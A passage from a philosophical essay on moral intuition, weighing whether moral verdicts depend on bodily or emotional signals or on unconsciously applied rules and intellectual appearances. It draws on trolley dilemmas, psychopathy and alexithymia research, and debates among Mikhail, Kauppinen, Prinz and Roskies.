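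Ayars also asks why people condemn pushing the man with a long pole as much as pushing him by hand, when hardly anyone has seen a pole used this way. Cushman can answer that the cached value belongs to a broader action, "harm a person", and he needs such broad actions anyway to explain why people object to poisoning someone's drink. But the theory predicts the verdict only if we have a reason to choose "harm a person" over "push with the hands" before we know the verdict.

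### Harm as a means and harm as a side effect

People object more to harm used as a means than to harm caused as a side effect. Bombing civilians to demoralise an enemy seems worse than bombing a military target knowing that nearby civilians will die, even if the bombs and the deaths are the same. Cushman explains this by treating the choice of a goal as an action with its own cached value. To stop the trolley with the man's body, a person has to adopt the goal of harming him, and adopting such goals has gone badly in the past. In the switch case, she only has to adopt the goal of diverting a trolley.

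Ayars replies that this compares the wrong things, because the person at the switch also knows that she will kill someone. Cushman therefore has to explain why intended harm has a worse cached value than merely foreseen harm. He could say that the model-free system registers only what people intend, but that would contradict what he and his colleagues have written, which is that cached values can attach to foreseen consequences too. In their later experiment, participants learned values for goals such as reaching a blue screen, but they also foresaw the blue screen, so the experiment can't separate the effect of intending a result from the effect of foreseeing it.

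Alternatively, he could say that people get punished more for intended harm than for side effects. Ayars thinks this is rarely true in childhood. A child who reaches for a toy, knowing that she will knock everything else off the shelf, gets into trouble even though she didn't want the other things to break. People excuse harmful side effects only when the harm is unavoidable and the benefit is large enough, and children seldom meet such cases.

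Ayars grants that this objection applies less to Crockett's earlier suggestion that the Pavlovian reaction interrupts thought as well as action. When a person following the tree of consequences comes to something horrible, she tends to stop there, which "prunes" whatever lies beyond. Suppose saving the five counts as +5 and killing the man as −1. In the switch case, the rescue and the death are on separate branches, so pruning the death leaves the rescue in place and raises the total from +4 to +5. If the switch instead opens a trapdoor that drops the man in front of the trolley, the rescue comes after his death on the same branch, so pruning removes both and lowers the total from +4 to 0.

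This explains the difference without requiring that people have learned separate values for intended and foreseen harm. However, it has trouble with the case where the side track loops back to the five. The man's body has to stop the trolley there too, so the rescue again comes after his death, and pruning should make people about as reluctant as they are with the trapdoor. Yet most people approve of turning the trolley. Cushman's explanation has the same problem, because the person at the switch needs the man to be hit. A defender of either explanation could answer that people think of the turn as diverting a threat, not as using a man to stop a trolley. But then the verdict depends on how people classify the action, and neither a cached value nor a reflex explains that.

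## Rules applied without feeling

If a verdict depends on how people classify an act, classification might account for most of moral intuition, and some theorists believe it does. On their view, people analyse an act and apply rules to it without noticing, and any feeling follows the verdict. A person might also learn a rule consciously and practise it until she no longer has to think about it. Either kind of rule could replace a bodily marker.

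### Analysing the act

John Mikhail, a legal scholar, and Marc Hauser, a psychologist, compare moral judgement with grammar. Native speakers hear immediately that a sentence is wrong but often can't state the rule it breaks. Mikhail's *Universal moral grammar* (2007) describes moral knowledge with concepts like those the linguist Noam Chomsky developed for language. Hauser and his colleagues also build on Chomsky in *Reviving Rawls's linguistic analogy*, and credit Rawls with an earlier version of the comparison. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, supporters think that the capacity for moral judgement and some limits on what a morality can contain are innate, and that culture shapes local moralities within those limits.

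On Mikhail's account, a person who hears about an act unconsciously works out the order of events and then what caused what. She marks some effects as bad, such as a death, and others as good. Next she separates the agent's goal and means from side effects. She assumes the agent is aiming at the good effects unless she has evidence to the contrary.

Finally, she applies principles to the result. One forbids battery, which is roughly physical contact the other person has not agreed to. Another, the doctrine of double effect, allows an act with a bad side effect if the good outweighs the bad and there is no less harmful way to achieve the good, but it does not allow someone to use the bad effect as a means.

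| | Switch | Footbridge |
|---|---|---|
| Act | The bystander turns a switch | The bystander pushes a man |
| What follows | The trolley leaves the main track, then hits the man | The man falls, then the trolley hits him and stops |
| Why the five survive | The trolley is no longer heading for them | The man's body blocks the trolley |
| Place of the harm | A side effect of the rescue | A means to the rescue |
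| Principle | Double effect allows it, since five lives outweigh one | The ban on battery applies, and double effect offers no exception |
| Verdict | Permissible | Wrong |

A computer program could carry out these steps if someone gave it the causal facts and a list of bad effects. So the two verdicts can differ without any feeling, though it doesn't follow that people reach them this way.

The same analysis covers cases that look different. Suppose a surgeon could save five dying patients by killing a healthy person for his organs. His death would again be the means of saving the others. Mikhail reports that 92% of a varied group of people called this wrong, while 90% accepted diverting the trolley. The analysis also explains why pushing the man with a long pole seems as bad as pushing him by hand, which was hard to explain with cached values. In both cases, the bystander uses the man's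 body without his consent.

The case where the side track loops back to the five is harder to explain. The man's body is a means there too, so turning the trolley should be wrong under the two principles, yet most people accept it. May (2018), in *The Limits of Emotion in Moral Judgment*, cites a meta-analysis in which people judged harm as a means only slightly worse than harm as a side effect. He thinks something close to double effect shapes ordinary judgement, though probably not the traditional doctrine.

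### Evidence for unconscious rules

Researchers look for unconscious rules by changing one feature of a story at a time. People judge it worse to kill an enemy than to let him die. They condemn a woman who puts poison in a colleague's coffee far less if she thought it was sugar. May argues that people quickly infer such features and classify the act accordingly, and that this unconscious process counts as reasoning. He adds that people can reason in accordance with a moral principle without holding it as a belief, as they do with the rules of logic.

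The rules also seem to work when little emotion is involved. In experiments by the philosophers Shaun Nichols and Ron Mallon, the acts threatened only teacups, and people still noticed which acts broke a rule. May also cites research suggesting that automatic moral judgements don't correlate strongly with felt emotion.

This evidence shows what people's verdicts depend on more clearly than how they reach them. A cached value for harming people might also respond to whether someone acted or stood by. According to *John Mikhail on Moral Intuitions*, Mikhail is looking for principles that, together with an analysis of the act in each case, mechanically produce every possible moral intuition. That would make the theory easier to test, because a mistaken principle would produce mistaken predictions about new cases. But another process could still produce the same verdicts.

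### How people might learn such rules

People could have unconscious rules without being born with them. Parents rarely explain the difference between causing harm and allowing it, but Nichols and colleagues have argued that children can infer it from examples.

Suppose a child hears adults object to four acts, each of which caused harm. The adults might be following a narrow rule against causing harm, or a broad rule that also forbids letting harm happen. Assume the examples are random and the broad rule covers equally many cases of both kinds. Under the broad rule, the chance that all four examples would be cases of causing harm is (1/2)⁴, or 1 in 16. Under the narrow rule, the chance is 1, so the examples favour the narrow rule by 16 to 1. The child needs no unpleasant feeling to draw this conclusion, although the adults may have objected because they had such a feeling.

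In earlier work, Nichols gave feeling a larger role. On his "sentimental rules" account, a rule becomes moral rather than merely conventional when people feel strongly about what it forbids. Someone without the feeling could still know that an act broke a rule, but the act would seem to her more like bad table manners than a moral wrong.

Nichols tested this in 2002 with disgusting breaches of etiquette, such as a man snorting and spitting into his napkin at dinner. People judged these breaches more serious than emotionally neutral ones, less permissible and less dependent on what an authority allowed. In a second experiment, people prone to disgust rated the disgusting breaches as more serious and less dependent on authority than others did, but not as less permissible. Royzman and colleagues later could not reproduce the result with a much larger sample, in which they measured proneness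 to disgust two weeks before the ratings. Their work also suggests that people object to disgusting acts partly because they think these acts harm others.

This removes the main experimental support for the claim that a rule can't become a moral one without feeling. But disgust at a napkin may be a poor test of whether rules against cruelty depend on feeling.

### Damage to emotional regions

If emotion only follows a moral verdict, losing emotion should leave verdicts unchanged. But Koenigs and colleagues, including Hauser, found that six patients with vmPFC damage approved of harm more often in the high-conflict dilemmas. This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the theory.

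Its defenders can reply that emotion affects what people choose to do but not their judgement, and May cites evidence that vmPFC damage in adulthood mainly impairs motivation. But Moretto and colleagues' results count against this reply and against Linquist and Bartol's similar suggestion.

A better reply is that emotion affects how much a harm counts. A patient may correctly analyse the push as battery used to save five people, but still give the battery too little weight. This explanation fits the patients' answers as well as the idea of a weakened cached value does. But it means that analysing the act does not settle the hard cases, since something else has to set the weight.

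The analysis may not be independent of moral judgement either. In the best-known example of the Knobe effect, people read about a company chairman who cared only about profit. When his programme harmed the environment, 82% said he had harmed it intentionally, but when it helped the environment, 77% said he had not helped it intentionally. In *Action trees and moral judgment*, the philosopher Joshua Knobe reports further experiments in which people's moral judgements seem to change how they divide an act into its parts. If so, people can't always complete the analysis before they judge.

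Mikhail can partly answer this, because on his account people label effects as good or bad before they decide which ones the agent intended. That would explain the chairman case, but not cases where people's judgement of the whole act changes how they analyse it. The vmPFC patients studied by Starita and colleagues did not show the effect, so perhaps emotion normally influences both how people analyse an act and how much weight they give each part.

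### Psychopathic traits

People can also apply rules that they know well. Those who know moral rules but care little about them might show how far rules alone can go. Psychopathy is a personality disorder whose symptoms include callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of guilt, and many people have mild forms of some of these traits. However, psychopathy is not a clear case of a missing bodily signal. People with the disorder sweat less while they wait for something painful, but in the students tested by Fagan and colleagues, callous attitudes were almost unrelated to skin conductance, a measure of sweating.

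Much of the debate concerns the difference between moral rules and conventions. From about the age of four, children judge hitting a classmate to be more serious than wearing pyjamas to school, and wrong even if the teacher allows it. In 1995, the psychologist James Blair reported that psychopathic prisoners did not make this distinction. Surprisingly, they judged breaches of convention to be as serious as moral breaches, and wrong even if an authority allowed them. One explanation is that they wanted to show they knew that breaking rules was wrong.

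Aharoni and colleagues (2012) removed this incentive by telling prisoners that the community regarded only half of the listed acts as moral violations. Prisoners with higher overall psychopathy scores then sorted the acts as accurately as those with lower scores. Prisoners with stronger emotional deficits or antisocial traits did somewhat worse, which partly supports Blair. The new instructions also made the task easier in one respect, because prisoners could answer correctly by reporting what other people think.

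The distinction between moral rules and conventions may be a poor test of moral understanding. May describes an experiment by Kelly and colleagues in which most people thought physical abuse in military training was very bad only if government policy prohibited it. By the usual test, these people had mistaken a moral rule for a convention.

Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, measured what people approve of separately from what they would do. They gave ten dilemmas to 102 French students, 91 of them women. In one, poisonous fumes are rising towards 53 hospital patients, and the reader can divert the fumes into a room where one patient is asleep. The students said whether this was acceptable and whether they would do it.

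Students with stronger psychopathic traits, specifically callousness and manipulation, more often said they would sacrifice someone, but they were not clearly more likely to call it acceptable. For every ten extra points on that part of the questionnaire, the odds of choosing the sacrifice rose by about 50%, while the odds of calling it acceptable rose by about 9%, which could easily be chance. The result for choice only just reached statistical significance, and Tassy and colleagues report no direct test of whether the two associations differed, so their title somewhat overstates the evidence.

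They also made the victim a relative of the student in half the dilemmas. This cut the odds of choosing the sacrifice by about two thirds but hardly changed how acceptable students found it, which is clearer evidence that people can think an act acceptable and still refuse to do it.

Tassy and colleagues suggest that earlier studies of psychopathy disagreed because they worded the question differently. When Cima and colleagues asked whether an act was moral, psychopathic offenders answered much as other people did. When other researchers asked a "Would you" question, people with more psychopathic traits gave more utilitarian responses. This explanation fits several studies, but not one by Glenn and colleagues (2009), who also asked a "Would you" question and found no difference in the answers.

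Cardinale and Marsh (2015), in *Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm*, found a more specific gap, mainly in judgements about causing fear. In their first study, 40 people rated how acceptable it would be to say various things to someone, including threats such as "You better watch your back". Those with more psychopathic traits found frightening statements more acceptable (a correlation of 0.35), but these traits were almost unrelated to answers on a questionnaire about the moral importance of physical harm. Because the two measures were very different, they then wrote 32 scenarios that varied fear and injury separately. Psychopathic traits again mainly affected judgements about fear.

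One might expect this pattern from people who rely on rules. Everyone learns an explicit rule against hitting, but hardly anyone learns a list of remarks that frighten people. Cardinale and Marsh cite brain scans suggesting that people with strong psychopathic traits rely more on abstract reasoning and general knowledge when they make moral judgments. Someone who judges that way could correctly condemn injuring people and still miss what is wrong with a threat.

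### Alexithymia and autism

People with alexithymia have difficulty identifying and describing their own emotions. This trait, which is not a diagnosis, affects about half of autistic people but less than a tenth of others. If moral judgements depend on noticing one's own emotional reactions, alexithymia should disrupt those judgements.

*The impact of Autism Spectrum Disorder and alexithymia on judgments* (Brewer, Marsh and colleagues, 2015) compared 25 autistic adults with 22 non-autistic adults who had similar levels of alexithymia. Everyone rated how acceptable it would be to say each of 100 emotional statements, such as "I broke your phone on purpose". They later chose which emotion each statement made them feel.

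The autistic and non-autistic adults gave similar ratings on average, but alexithymia strongly predicted unusual ratings among the non-autistic adults (a correlation of 0.72). Those with more alexithymia found it more acceptable to upset, frighten or anger people and less acceptable to make them happy. Among the autistic adults, the correlation was −0.05. Alexithymia varied less in the autistic group, but that alone would have reduced the correlation only to about 0.55, so it is unlikely to explain the difference between the two correlations.

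Brewer and colleagues suggest that autistic people may rely on learnt social norms where others use their feelings. That would be a good example of a rule replacing an emotional signal, but they did not test it directly. They also mention that autistic people may differ in how well they foresee an act's consequences. The samples were small, and rating what is acceptable to say tests manners as well as morals. They did not measure bodily responses, so people who couldn't name their feelings may still have had them.

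In studies of sacrificial dilemmas, people in the general population with higher levels of alexithymia tend to give more utilitarian responses. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia* (Patil and Silani, 2014) attributes this to weaker concern for others. *Divergent roles of autistic and alexithymic traits in utilitarian moral judgments*, a later study of autistic adults, found a normal overall pattern of answers, which it attributes to autistic and alexithymic traits having opposite effects. If alexithymia influences autistic people's answers to dilemmas, they can't be relying on rules alone, at least when the stakes are high.

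### Kennett's argument

In *Autism, Empathy and Moral Agency* (2002), the philosopher Jeanette Kennett used autism to argue that moral concern can come from reason. Psychopaths and autistic people both seem to have trouble with empathy, yet many autistic people care deeply about doing the right thing, and some work out by explicit reasoning what others pick up without effort. A lack of empathy therefore can't explain why psychopaths lack moral concern. Following Kant, Kennett argued that the essential thing is a concern to act on reasons, including those that other people's interests provide.

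Psychopaths often lack this concern even where their own interests are at stake. May retells the story of a burglar who beat an old man for shouting, lay down in the house to rest, and woke to find the police there. The burglar's behavior looks like a failure of reason as well as sympathy.

Kennett's critics question whether autistic people lack the relevant feelings. On many accounts, autistic people find it harder to work out what someone feels, but are no less compassionate once they understand. Brewer and colleagues cite evidence that alexithymia, not autism itself, explains the empathy deficits found in autistic people. If so, many of the people Kennett discusses may have ordinary sympathy, which could be the source of their moral concern.

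The philosopher Victoria McGeer replied that autistic people's moral concern may come from an emotion other than empathy, a strong attachment to order. Someone may follow rules carefully because disorder distresses her. On that view, reason alone does not move her.

McGeer's reply matters more for moral motivation than for moral intuition. An attachment to order might lead someone to learn rules and keep to them, but that person could then reach each verdict by applying a rule, without a separate feeling about every lie or broken promise. The best test of Kennett's view would be to study autistic people who also have severe alexithymia and little sympathy for others. The ratings that Brewer and colleagues collected give her view some support, but they measure what people find acceptable, not what they care about.

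### When a practised rule becomes an intuition

A new nurse learns not to discuss patients where strangers can hear. At first she has to remember the rule and check whether it applies. Years later, a colleague mentions a patient's diagnosis in a crowded lift, and she immediately thinks he shouldn't have. Her verdict is now a moral intuition because it came to mind quickly and without conscious inference, even if she could cite the rule. May reports a similar view from Kennett and Cordelia Fine, who argue that conscious reasoning can shape later automatic reactions.

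Speed alone doesn't establish this, since people can make simple inferences very quickly. A better test would keep the nurse's mind busy while she judges, for example by having her remember a string of digits. If her verdict stayed as fast and accurate as before, she probably wasn't working it out consciously. The verdict should also come to her unprompted, as it did in the lift.

The studies of psychopathic traits did not test whether participants answered by intuition or by reasoning. Tassy and colleagues let students take the questionnaires away and return them later, and Cardinale and Marsh let people work at their own pace, so the participants may have reasoned their way to every answer. The results show that someone with little concern for others can know what is acceptable, but that knowledge alone is not a moral intuition.

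### Conflicts, exceptions and new cases

Rules are least helpful when they conflict. Double effect requires the good to outweigh the bad, but it gives no way to compare them. Five deaths are worse than one, but it is much less clear how many broken legs an act must prevent to justify a death. People also seem to follow other rules about consequences. According to May, they are more willing to accept harm to one person if refusing would leave nobody better off, as when soldiers will kill the crying baby anyway. Adding this rule helps with the baby case, but the new rule may conflict with the others.

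Exceptions raise a similar problem. Suppose a hospital bans phones on a ward, and a visitor uses one to call for help when a patient collapses. She has broken the rule as worded, but few people would want to apply it to her. In *Moral Appraisals Guide Intuitive Legal Determinations*, Flanagan, de Almeida and colleagues ran six studies with 2,541 people on cases where a rule's wording conflicts with deeper values. People's views of the rule's worth and of the person's character influenced whether they applied the rule literally. If people need a moral judgement to apply a rule sensibly, the rule can't be the only source of their verdict. Whoever writes the rule could include exceptions, but only the ones they foresee.

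New cases are difficult for the same reason. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares simple moral rules to the assumption that the largest of several similar objects is the heaviest. That is usually true, but it fails predictably when a smaller object is denser. "Do no harm" may likewise fail in an emergency. Bodily markers can also fail in new cases, because they depend on past experience. But a person who is upset by the fear in someone's face can notice a cruel threat that no rule mentions.

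## Moral intuition as an intellectual appearance

A person who rejects the footbridge push because it breaks a rule against harming people may, when asked why harming people is wrong, reply that it just is. Moral philosophers called intuitionists think she can be justified in saying so, because a moral claim can seem true to a person who merely thinks about it, much as a truth of logic can. On this view, a moral intuition is an intellectual appearance, which needs no bodily marker and perhaps no feeling.

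### How a moral claim can seem true

In one visual illusion, two squares on a checkerboard look like different shades of grey even to someone who has checked that they are the same. Kauppinen, in *A Humean Theory of Moral Intuition*, describes a popular view on which intuitions are appearances too, but come from thinking. He quotes the philosopher Michael Huemer, who defines an intuition as a state in which something seems true as a result of thinking about it. The seeming must not depend on inference from other beliefs, or come from perception, memory or introspection. For example, it seems true that nothing can be both blue and yellow all over.

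Suppose a student considers the claim that it is wrong to punish people for crimes they did not commit. She has no particular victim in mind, but the claim seems true as soon as she understands it. Her heart rate stays the same and she notices no unpleasant feeling. The claim is not true by definition, since a strict utilitarian would accept such a punishment if it prevented a deadly riot. The student has a moral intuition by Huemer's definition. She also has one in the psychologists' sense if the verdict comes to her quickly and she accepts it.

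The student's steady heart rate and her own impression do not rule out a bodily marker or some affect. But the intuitionist's explanation relies only on what she understands and does not require a feeling.

Robert Audi explains the same verdict through self-evidence. According to Kauppinen, Audi regards intuitions as beliefs and calls a claim self-evident if adequately understanding it is enough to justify believing it. Like Ross, he allows that a self-evident claim may not be obvious at first. For example, it takes a moment to see that having great-grandchildren requires at least four generations. People can also reject a self-evident moral claim because of indoctrination, a bad theory or self-interest.

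Intuitionists disagree about which moral claims are self-evident. Henry Sidgwick accepted only very general principles, such as that one person's good matters no more than another's, and derived a form of utilitarianism from them. Ross accepted several separate duties, including keeping promises and not injuring people. H. A. Prichard thought people first see what they should do in a particular case, so someone who can't see that she ought to pay this debt won't see that she ought to pay debts in general. All three were careful philosophers who presumably understood each other's claims. Audi can say that some of them were misled, but his theory gives no easy way to tell which.

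Evidence from brain damage seems to count against comparing moral intuition with logic. Allman and Woodward (2008), in *What Are Moral Intuitions and Why Should We Care About Them?*, argue that if moral intuition were like mathematical insight, people who lost brain regions used for emotion but kept those used for mathematics would have normal moral intuitions, and they do not. But the six patients whom Koenigs and colleagues studied judged differently from other people only in the high-conflict dilemmas. Ross could say that these patients still saw that harming someone counts against an act and saving lives counts in its favour, and that the damage affected how they weighed the two. Allman and Woodward also discuss only intuitions about particular cases, and suspect that intuitions about general principles depend more on the regions people use for logic and mathematics.

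### Kauppinen's argument that moral intuitions are emotions

Kauppinen agrees with Huemer that intuitions are appearances, but he thinks that the moral ones consist of emotions. His argument has six steps:

1. An intuition is a state that gives a person some justification for a belief, or at least a credible starting point, without her having to infer that belief from anything else.
2. Certain appearances do this. They arise spontaneously and attract a person to believe something, but they are not themselves beliefs.
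3. Moral appearances often have a distinctive feel and move people to act, unlike logical ones.
4. Purely intellectual appearances could not explain this feel and pull.
5. Certain emotions are appearances and have the same feel and pull.
6. The best explanation is therefore that moral intuitions consist of these emotions.

The first step defines intuitions by their function and leaves open what performs it. This definition excludes some of what psychologists call intuition, such as a quick guess that rainy summers increase sales of holidays in the sun.

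For the second step, Kauppinen points out that something can seem true to a person who knows it is false. For example, it seems that for any condition there must be a set of exactly the things that meet it, but logicians have shown that this leads to a contradiction. A person who knows this may still find that it seems true, but they are not irrational in the way that someone with contradictory beliefs is. Timothy Williamson objects that introspection reveals no special experience here, only an inclination to believe. Elijah Chudnoff replies that an intuition may consist of ordinary thoughts, as a melody consists of notes, so Williamson may be looking for the wrong thing. Neither Williamson's account nor Chudnoff's gives the body a role.

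The third step rests on examples. As a teenager, Kauppinen read descriptions of torture in books about the Holocaust, and seeing that torture is wrong was a far more powerful experience than grasping a rule of logic. He also describes passing a beggar in the rain. He believes giving money to beggars does more harm than good, yet it sometimes seems to him that he ought to give this time, and he feels drawn to do it.

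The torture example is an uneven comparison, because a description of torture is horrifying whether or not the reader learns anything about ethics from it. When the student thinks about punishing the innocent in general terms, her experience may be much closer to grasping a rule of logic. Kauppinen claims only that moral intuitions *often* have a special feel and pull. This is plausible, but it supports a conclusion only about the intuitions that have that feel and pull.

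The fourth step assumes that no purely cognitive state can move anyone to act, which some philosophers deny. Even if they are wrong, an intellectual appearance might occur together with something else that motivates the person. The beggar's face may make it seem to Kauppinen that he ought to give and also arouse his pity, and the pity could be what draws him to give.

To support the fifth step, Kauppinen compares moral emotions with fear. A nervous passenger can fear flying while believing it is safe, so her fear presents the flight as dangerous without being a belief that it is dangerous. Anger can present an act as wrong in the same way, but not all anger does. Kauppinen resents people who drive slowly in good weather, but he doesn't expect anyone else to. When a driver cuts in front of him, he expects others to share his anger and is disposed to blame them if they don't. He thinks this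 expectation makes the anger moral.

Kauppinen describes the expectation as a disposition, since the emotion could not justify a moral belief if it already contained one. But football supporters may also resent people who aren't outraged by a referee's mistake, though few of them think the mistake was immoral. Kauppinen could answer that moral emotions are properly felt from a point of view that people with different interests could share. In that case, the feel of the anger alone would not show whether it is a trustworthy moral response.

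The last step is the weakest, because emotions might merely accompany intellectual appearances. Kauppinen's modest reply is that some moral intuitions consist of emotions and others may not. The bolder reply compares being wrong with being funny. Nothing seems funny to a person with no sense of humour, although she can take other people's word that something is funny. If an act's wrongness depends on whether people would disapprove of it from a shared point of view, perhaps it can't seem wrong to someone incapable of disapproval, who could at best infer that it is wrong.

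The bold reply depends on a disputed theory of what wrongness is. The modest reply is easier to accept, but it allows for moral intuitions without emotion. Kauppinen suspects that if there are two kinds of moral intuition, the intellectual ones are mostly about general principles and the emotional ones about particular cases. The student's intuition about punishment would then be a good candidate for the intellectual kind.

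### Whether an emotion needs a body

Kauppinen says that strong moral intuitions may show in tense fists or a faster heartbeat, but he doesn't define emotions by such changes. He uses Uriah Kriegel's example of grieving for a grandfather. The loss shows up in the feeling itself, so the grief is not a set of bodily sensations plus an unfelt thought that something is lost. On this view, a moral intuition may need affect without needing a bodily marker, though the body may still help cause the feeling.

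Jesse Prinz holds that emotions are perceptions of changes in the body. In a passage that May quotes, he calls them "somatic signals", not cognitive states, and adds that they "represent concerns". Similarly, the position of a fuel gauge's needle is only a physical state, but it indicates how much fuel is left. A racing heart might likewise indicate that a person is in danger, and an angry person's bodily state might indicate that someone has wronged her.

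If Prinz is right about emotions and Kauppinen's bold reply is right about intuitions, then every moral intuition about what is right or wrong involves a bodily marker. Prinz can still accept some calm verdicts, since, according to May, he grounds basic moral beliefs in emotions or in dispositions to feel them. A person who calmly calls torture wrong might feel outrage if she witnessed it.

Prinz and Kauppinen would disagree about whether someone whose brain represented no bodily changes could still be indignant about a cruel act. On Prinz's view, no such person could exist. None of the patient studies has found such a person. Patients with pure autonomic failure don't settle the disagreement, because their brains may still represent bodily changes.

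### Whether affect discredits an intuition

The philosopher Frances Kamm builds moral principles from her responses to detailed cases. In a passage that Allman and Woodward quote, she says that these responses are judgements about what is permissible, not emotional responses, and that if correct they should be truths independent of experience, like mathematical truths. Allman and Woodward take her to believe that emotion would disqualify an intuition as evidence, but that people can have intuitions free of emotion. Many critics of moral intuition agree that emotion often distorts judgement, but they think emotion is unavoidable and conclude that intuitions are unreliable.

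Allman and Woodward reject the assumption that emotion makes an intuition worse evidence. They also doubt that anyone can follow the advice to set emotional intuitions aside, since much emotional processing is unconscious and people often can't tell whether it influenced them. If so, Kamm's sincere report that her responses are unemotional doesn't show that they are.

Allman and Woodward illustrate the value of trained responses with two nurses caring for a premature baby. The less experienced nurse notices that the baby is lethargic and that her temperature has fallen, but thinks the baby is stable. The experienced nurse sees mottled skin and a rounded belly, feels that something is wrong and alerts the doctor. The baby has an infection that would probably have killed her. Allman and Woodward think experience can train moral responses in the same way, and that emotion helps people combine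 more information than they could consciously consider.

Kauppinen objects that nurses learn from clear feedback and moral judges don't. A nurse can see whether a baby's fever rises or falls, but a teacher who wrongly decides that he may break a promise to a student in order to rest gets no comparable sign of his mistake. He might see that the student is upset and realize he disappointed her, but he wouldn't learn whether his reason was good enough. With such feedback, people can get better at noticing what others feel, which is useful for moral judgement, without learning how much those feelings should count.

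That more limited benefit fits another of Allman and Woodward's examples. A woman with early frontal damage watched a concentration camp survivor describe how he and two other boys had promised to stick together. When one boy began to limp, German soldiers shot him, and his friends were too frightened to protest. She said the survivor's strongest emotions were pain, anger and sadness, but didn't mention the guilt or shame that other people usually include. She rated his conduct 2 on a scale from −5 to 5, and explained that either three people would die or just one. Her explanation left out the promise, which most people would think matters, though her verdict may well be right, since a protest would probably have achieved nothing. One patient can't show that the missing emotion caused the omission, especially when early damage affects so much else.

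Emotions also differ in what they respond to. Kauppinen notes that resentment can be a response to someone using a person merely as a means, which is at least arguably relevant to right and wrong. A bad mood after a sleepless night has no such relevance. We therefore learn little about an intuition's value as evidence from the fact that it involved affect, unless we also know which emotion it was and what set it off.

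### How much the feeling contributes

May accepts that emotions often accompany moral judgements and can help people reason, for instance by drawing attention to someone's suffering. But he thinks there is no compelling evidence that feelings alone are necessary or sufficient for a moral judgement. If someone steals his wallet, he is angry and also believes that the thief had no justification. To find out whether the anger contributes to his moral judgement, researchers have to separate it from the belief.

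Researchers have tried to do this by inducing feelings unrelated to the act being judged. In one of the hypnosis experiments, people rated how wrong an act of bribery was from 0 to 100. The average was about 79 in the control group and 91 among people made to feel disgusted. Both groups condemned the bribery, so the disgust changed only how harshly they judged it. In other experiments, irritating noise made people slightly harsher about some wrongs, and cheerful classical music slightly increased their praise for good acts. Some of these changes moved the average from near the middle of the scale to just past the middle, but the results came from a single laboratory.

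Like the other experiments with unrelated disgust, these are weak evidence against a theory like Kauppinen's, which concerns emotions directed at the act itself. But this also makes his theory hard to test, because if the feeling and the negative view of the act are inseparable, researchers can't remove one and observe the effect of the other.

Evidence from brain damage comes closest to separating them. Starita and colleagues' patients with vmPFC damage recognised that severe harms were worse outcomes than mild ones, yet condemned the severe harms only slightly more. How strongly people condemn an act therefore seems to depend on something besides knowing how bad the outcome is, and a feeling is a reasonable candidate. May's preferred explanation for such results is that blunted emotion makes patients pay too little attention to morally relevant facts. This fits the study less well, because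 the patients had noticed the severity. Still, the damage may directly disrupt their use of that information, whether or not a feeling normally conveys it.

### A verdict that moves nobody

The student who finds it wrong to punish the innocent might feel no inclination to do anything about it. Some philosophers, known as internalists, would say she has not made a moral judgement at all. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *moral judgment and motivation* explains that internalism, in its strong form, says a moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation, even if self-interest outweighs it. If this is true, an intellectual appearance that leaves a person completely unmoved cannot give her a moral judgement.

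In *Are ethical judgments intrinsically motivational?*, Roskies (2003) argues that people with vmPFC damage are "walking counterexamples" to internalism because they have normal moral beliefs but no inclination to act on them. She concludes that internalism is false unless its defenders weaken it enough to accommodate these patients, which would make it uninteresting.

The philosopher Michael Cholbi replies that the patients may not hold the beliefs. They might be reasoning only hypothetically, for example that if enslaving people is wrong, so is selling them. Roskies (2006), in *Patients With Ventromedial Frontal Damage Have Moral Beliefs*, answers that someone who accepted only this conditional couldn't say whether selling people *is* wrong, and the patients can. Cholbi also argues that people's actions are evidence of their beliefs, so the patients' conduct casts doubt on what they say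 they believe. Roskies objects that if this means people must always be motivated to act on their moral beliefs, Cholbi is assuming what is in dispute. If it means only that they usually are, the patients could be exceptions.

Finally, Cholbi questioned whether people who are bad at reading other minds can reliably report their own beliefs. Roskies points out that the patients pass the standard tests for understanding that another person has a false belief. They fail a test about social blunders, but that test also requires them to judge how a remark makes someone feel.

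In Roskies's model, a person needs the vmPFC to acquire moral concepts but not to keep using them. In healthy people it also connects moral beliefs with the systems that produce emotion and action. Damage can break this connection but leave the beliefs intact, much as damage to the hippocampus prevents new memories but spares old ones. The link between moral judgement and motivation would then be a fact about how human brains are wired, not part of what a moral judgement is.

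Roskies defeats the claim that the patients only reason hypothetically, but two parts of her case are less secure. She wrote before the dilemma studies of 2007, which found that some of these patients' verdicts are not normal. It is also difficult to show that someone has *no* motivation, because a person who fails to act behaves the same way whether she had a weak motive that was outweighed or no motive at all. Leary (2017), in *Defending internalists from acquired sociopaths*, argues that the patients make weaker judgements about what they ought to do and are therefore less motivated, so a desire for something immediate easily outweighs their motivation. The small effect of severity on condemnation in Starita and colleagues' study fits Leary's account.

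Jasser (2017), in *Motivational Internalism and Normativity*, replies that the patients' problem isn't specifically moral. One man needed two hours to get ready for work and spent some whole days shaving and washing his hair. She suggests that internalism should be about what a person thinks she ought to do all things considered, whether the reasons are moral or prudential. This is a good correction to descriptions of the patients as people with a purely moral defect, but it doesn't save internalism. If the man judged that he ought, all things considered, to leave for work and had no motivation to do so, he would also be a counterexample to the broader claim. Jasser would have to show that he never made the judgement or that he had some motivation.

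Kauppinen (2013), in *Intuition and Belief in Moral Motivation*, proposes a compromise in which moral intuitions motivate people because they consist of emotions, while moral beliefs are ordinary beliefs that may leave a person unmoved. The patients could then have moral beliefs without the corresponding intuitions. This depends on his earlier argument that moral intuitions are emotions. If some intuitions are intellectual, as his modest reply allows, those might also leave a person unmoved.

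A verdict can also matter when it doesn't move the person who reaches it. Imagine an exhausted member of a hospital ethics committee who sees immediately that a proposed trial would exploit its patients, but no longer cares. Her colleagues stop the trial because of what she tells them. It would be odd to say that she had made no moral judgement, since they acted on it. But she couldn't be relied on to protect the patients if she were alone with them, and a functional substitute for a bodily marker would have to reliably motivate whoever makes the judgement.

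### Which disagreements are about words

Kauppinen imagines that after reading about the footbridge case 468 times he feels nothing, but is still drawn to think that pushing the man is wrong. He would no longer call this an intuition, only an "intuitive attraction". A psychologist might still call it an intuition. The two can agree about everything that happens in his mind if they describe it without that word, so this part of the dispute is verbal. They might still have a substantive disagreement about whether the unfelt attraction is weaker evidence than the old feeling, as Kauppinen thinks. That is a question about justification, and recordings of heartbeats or brain activity could not settle it alone.

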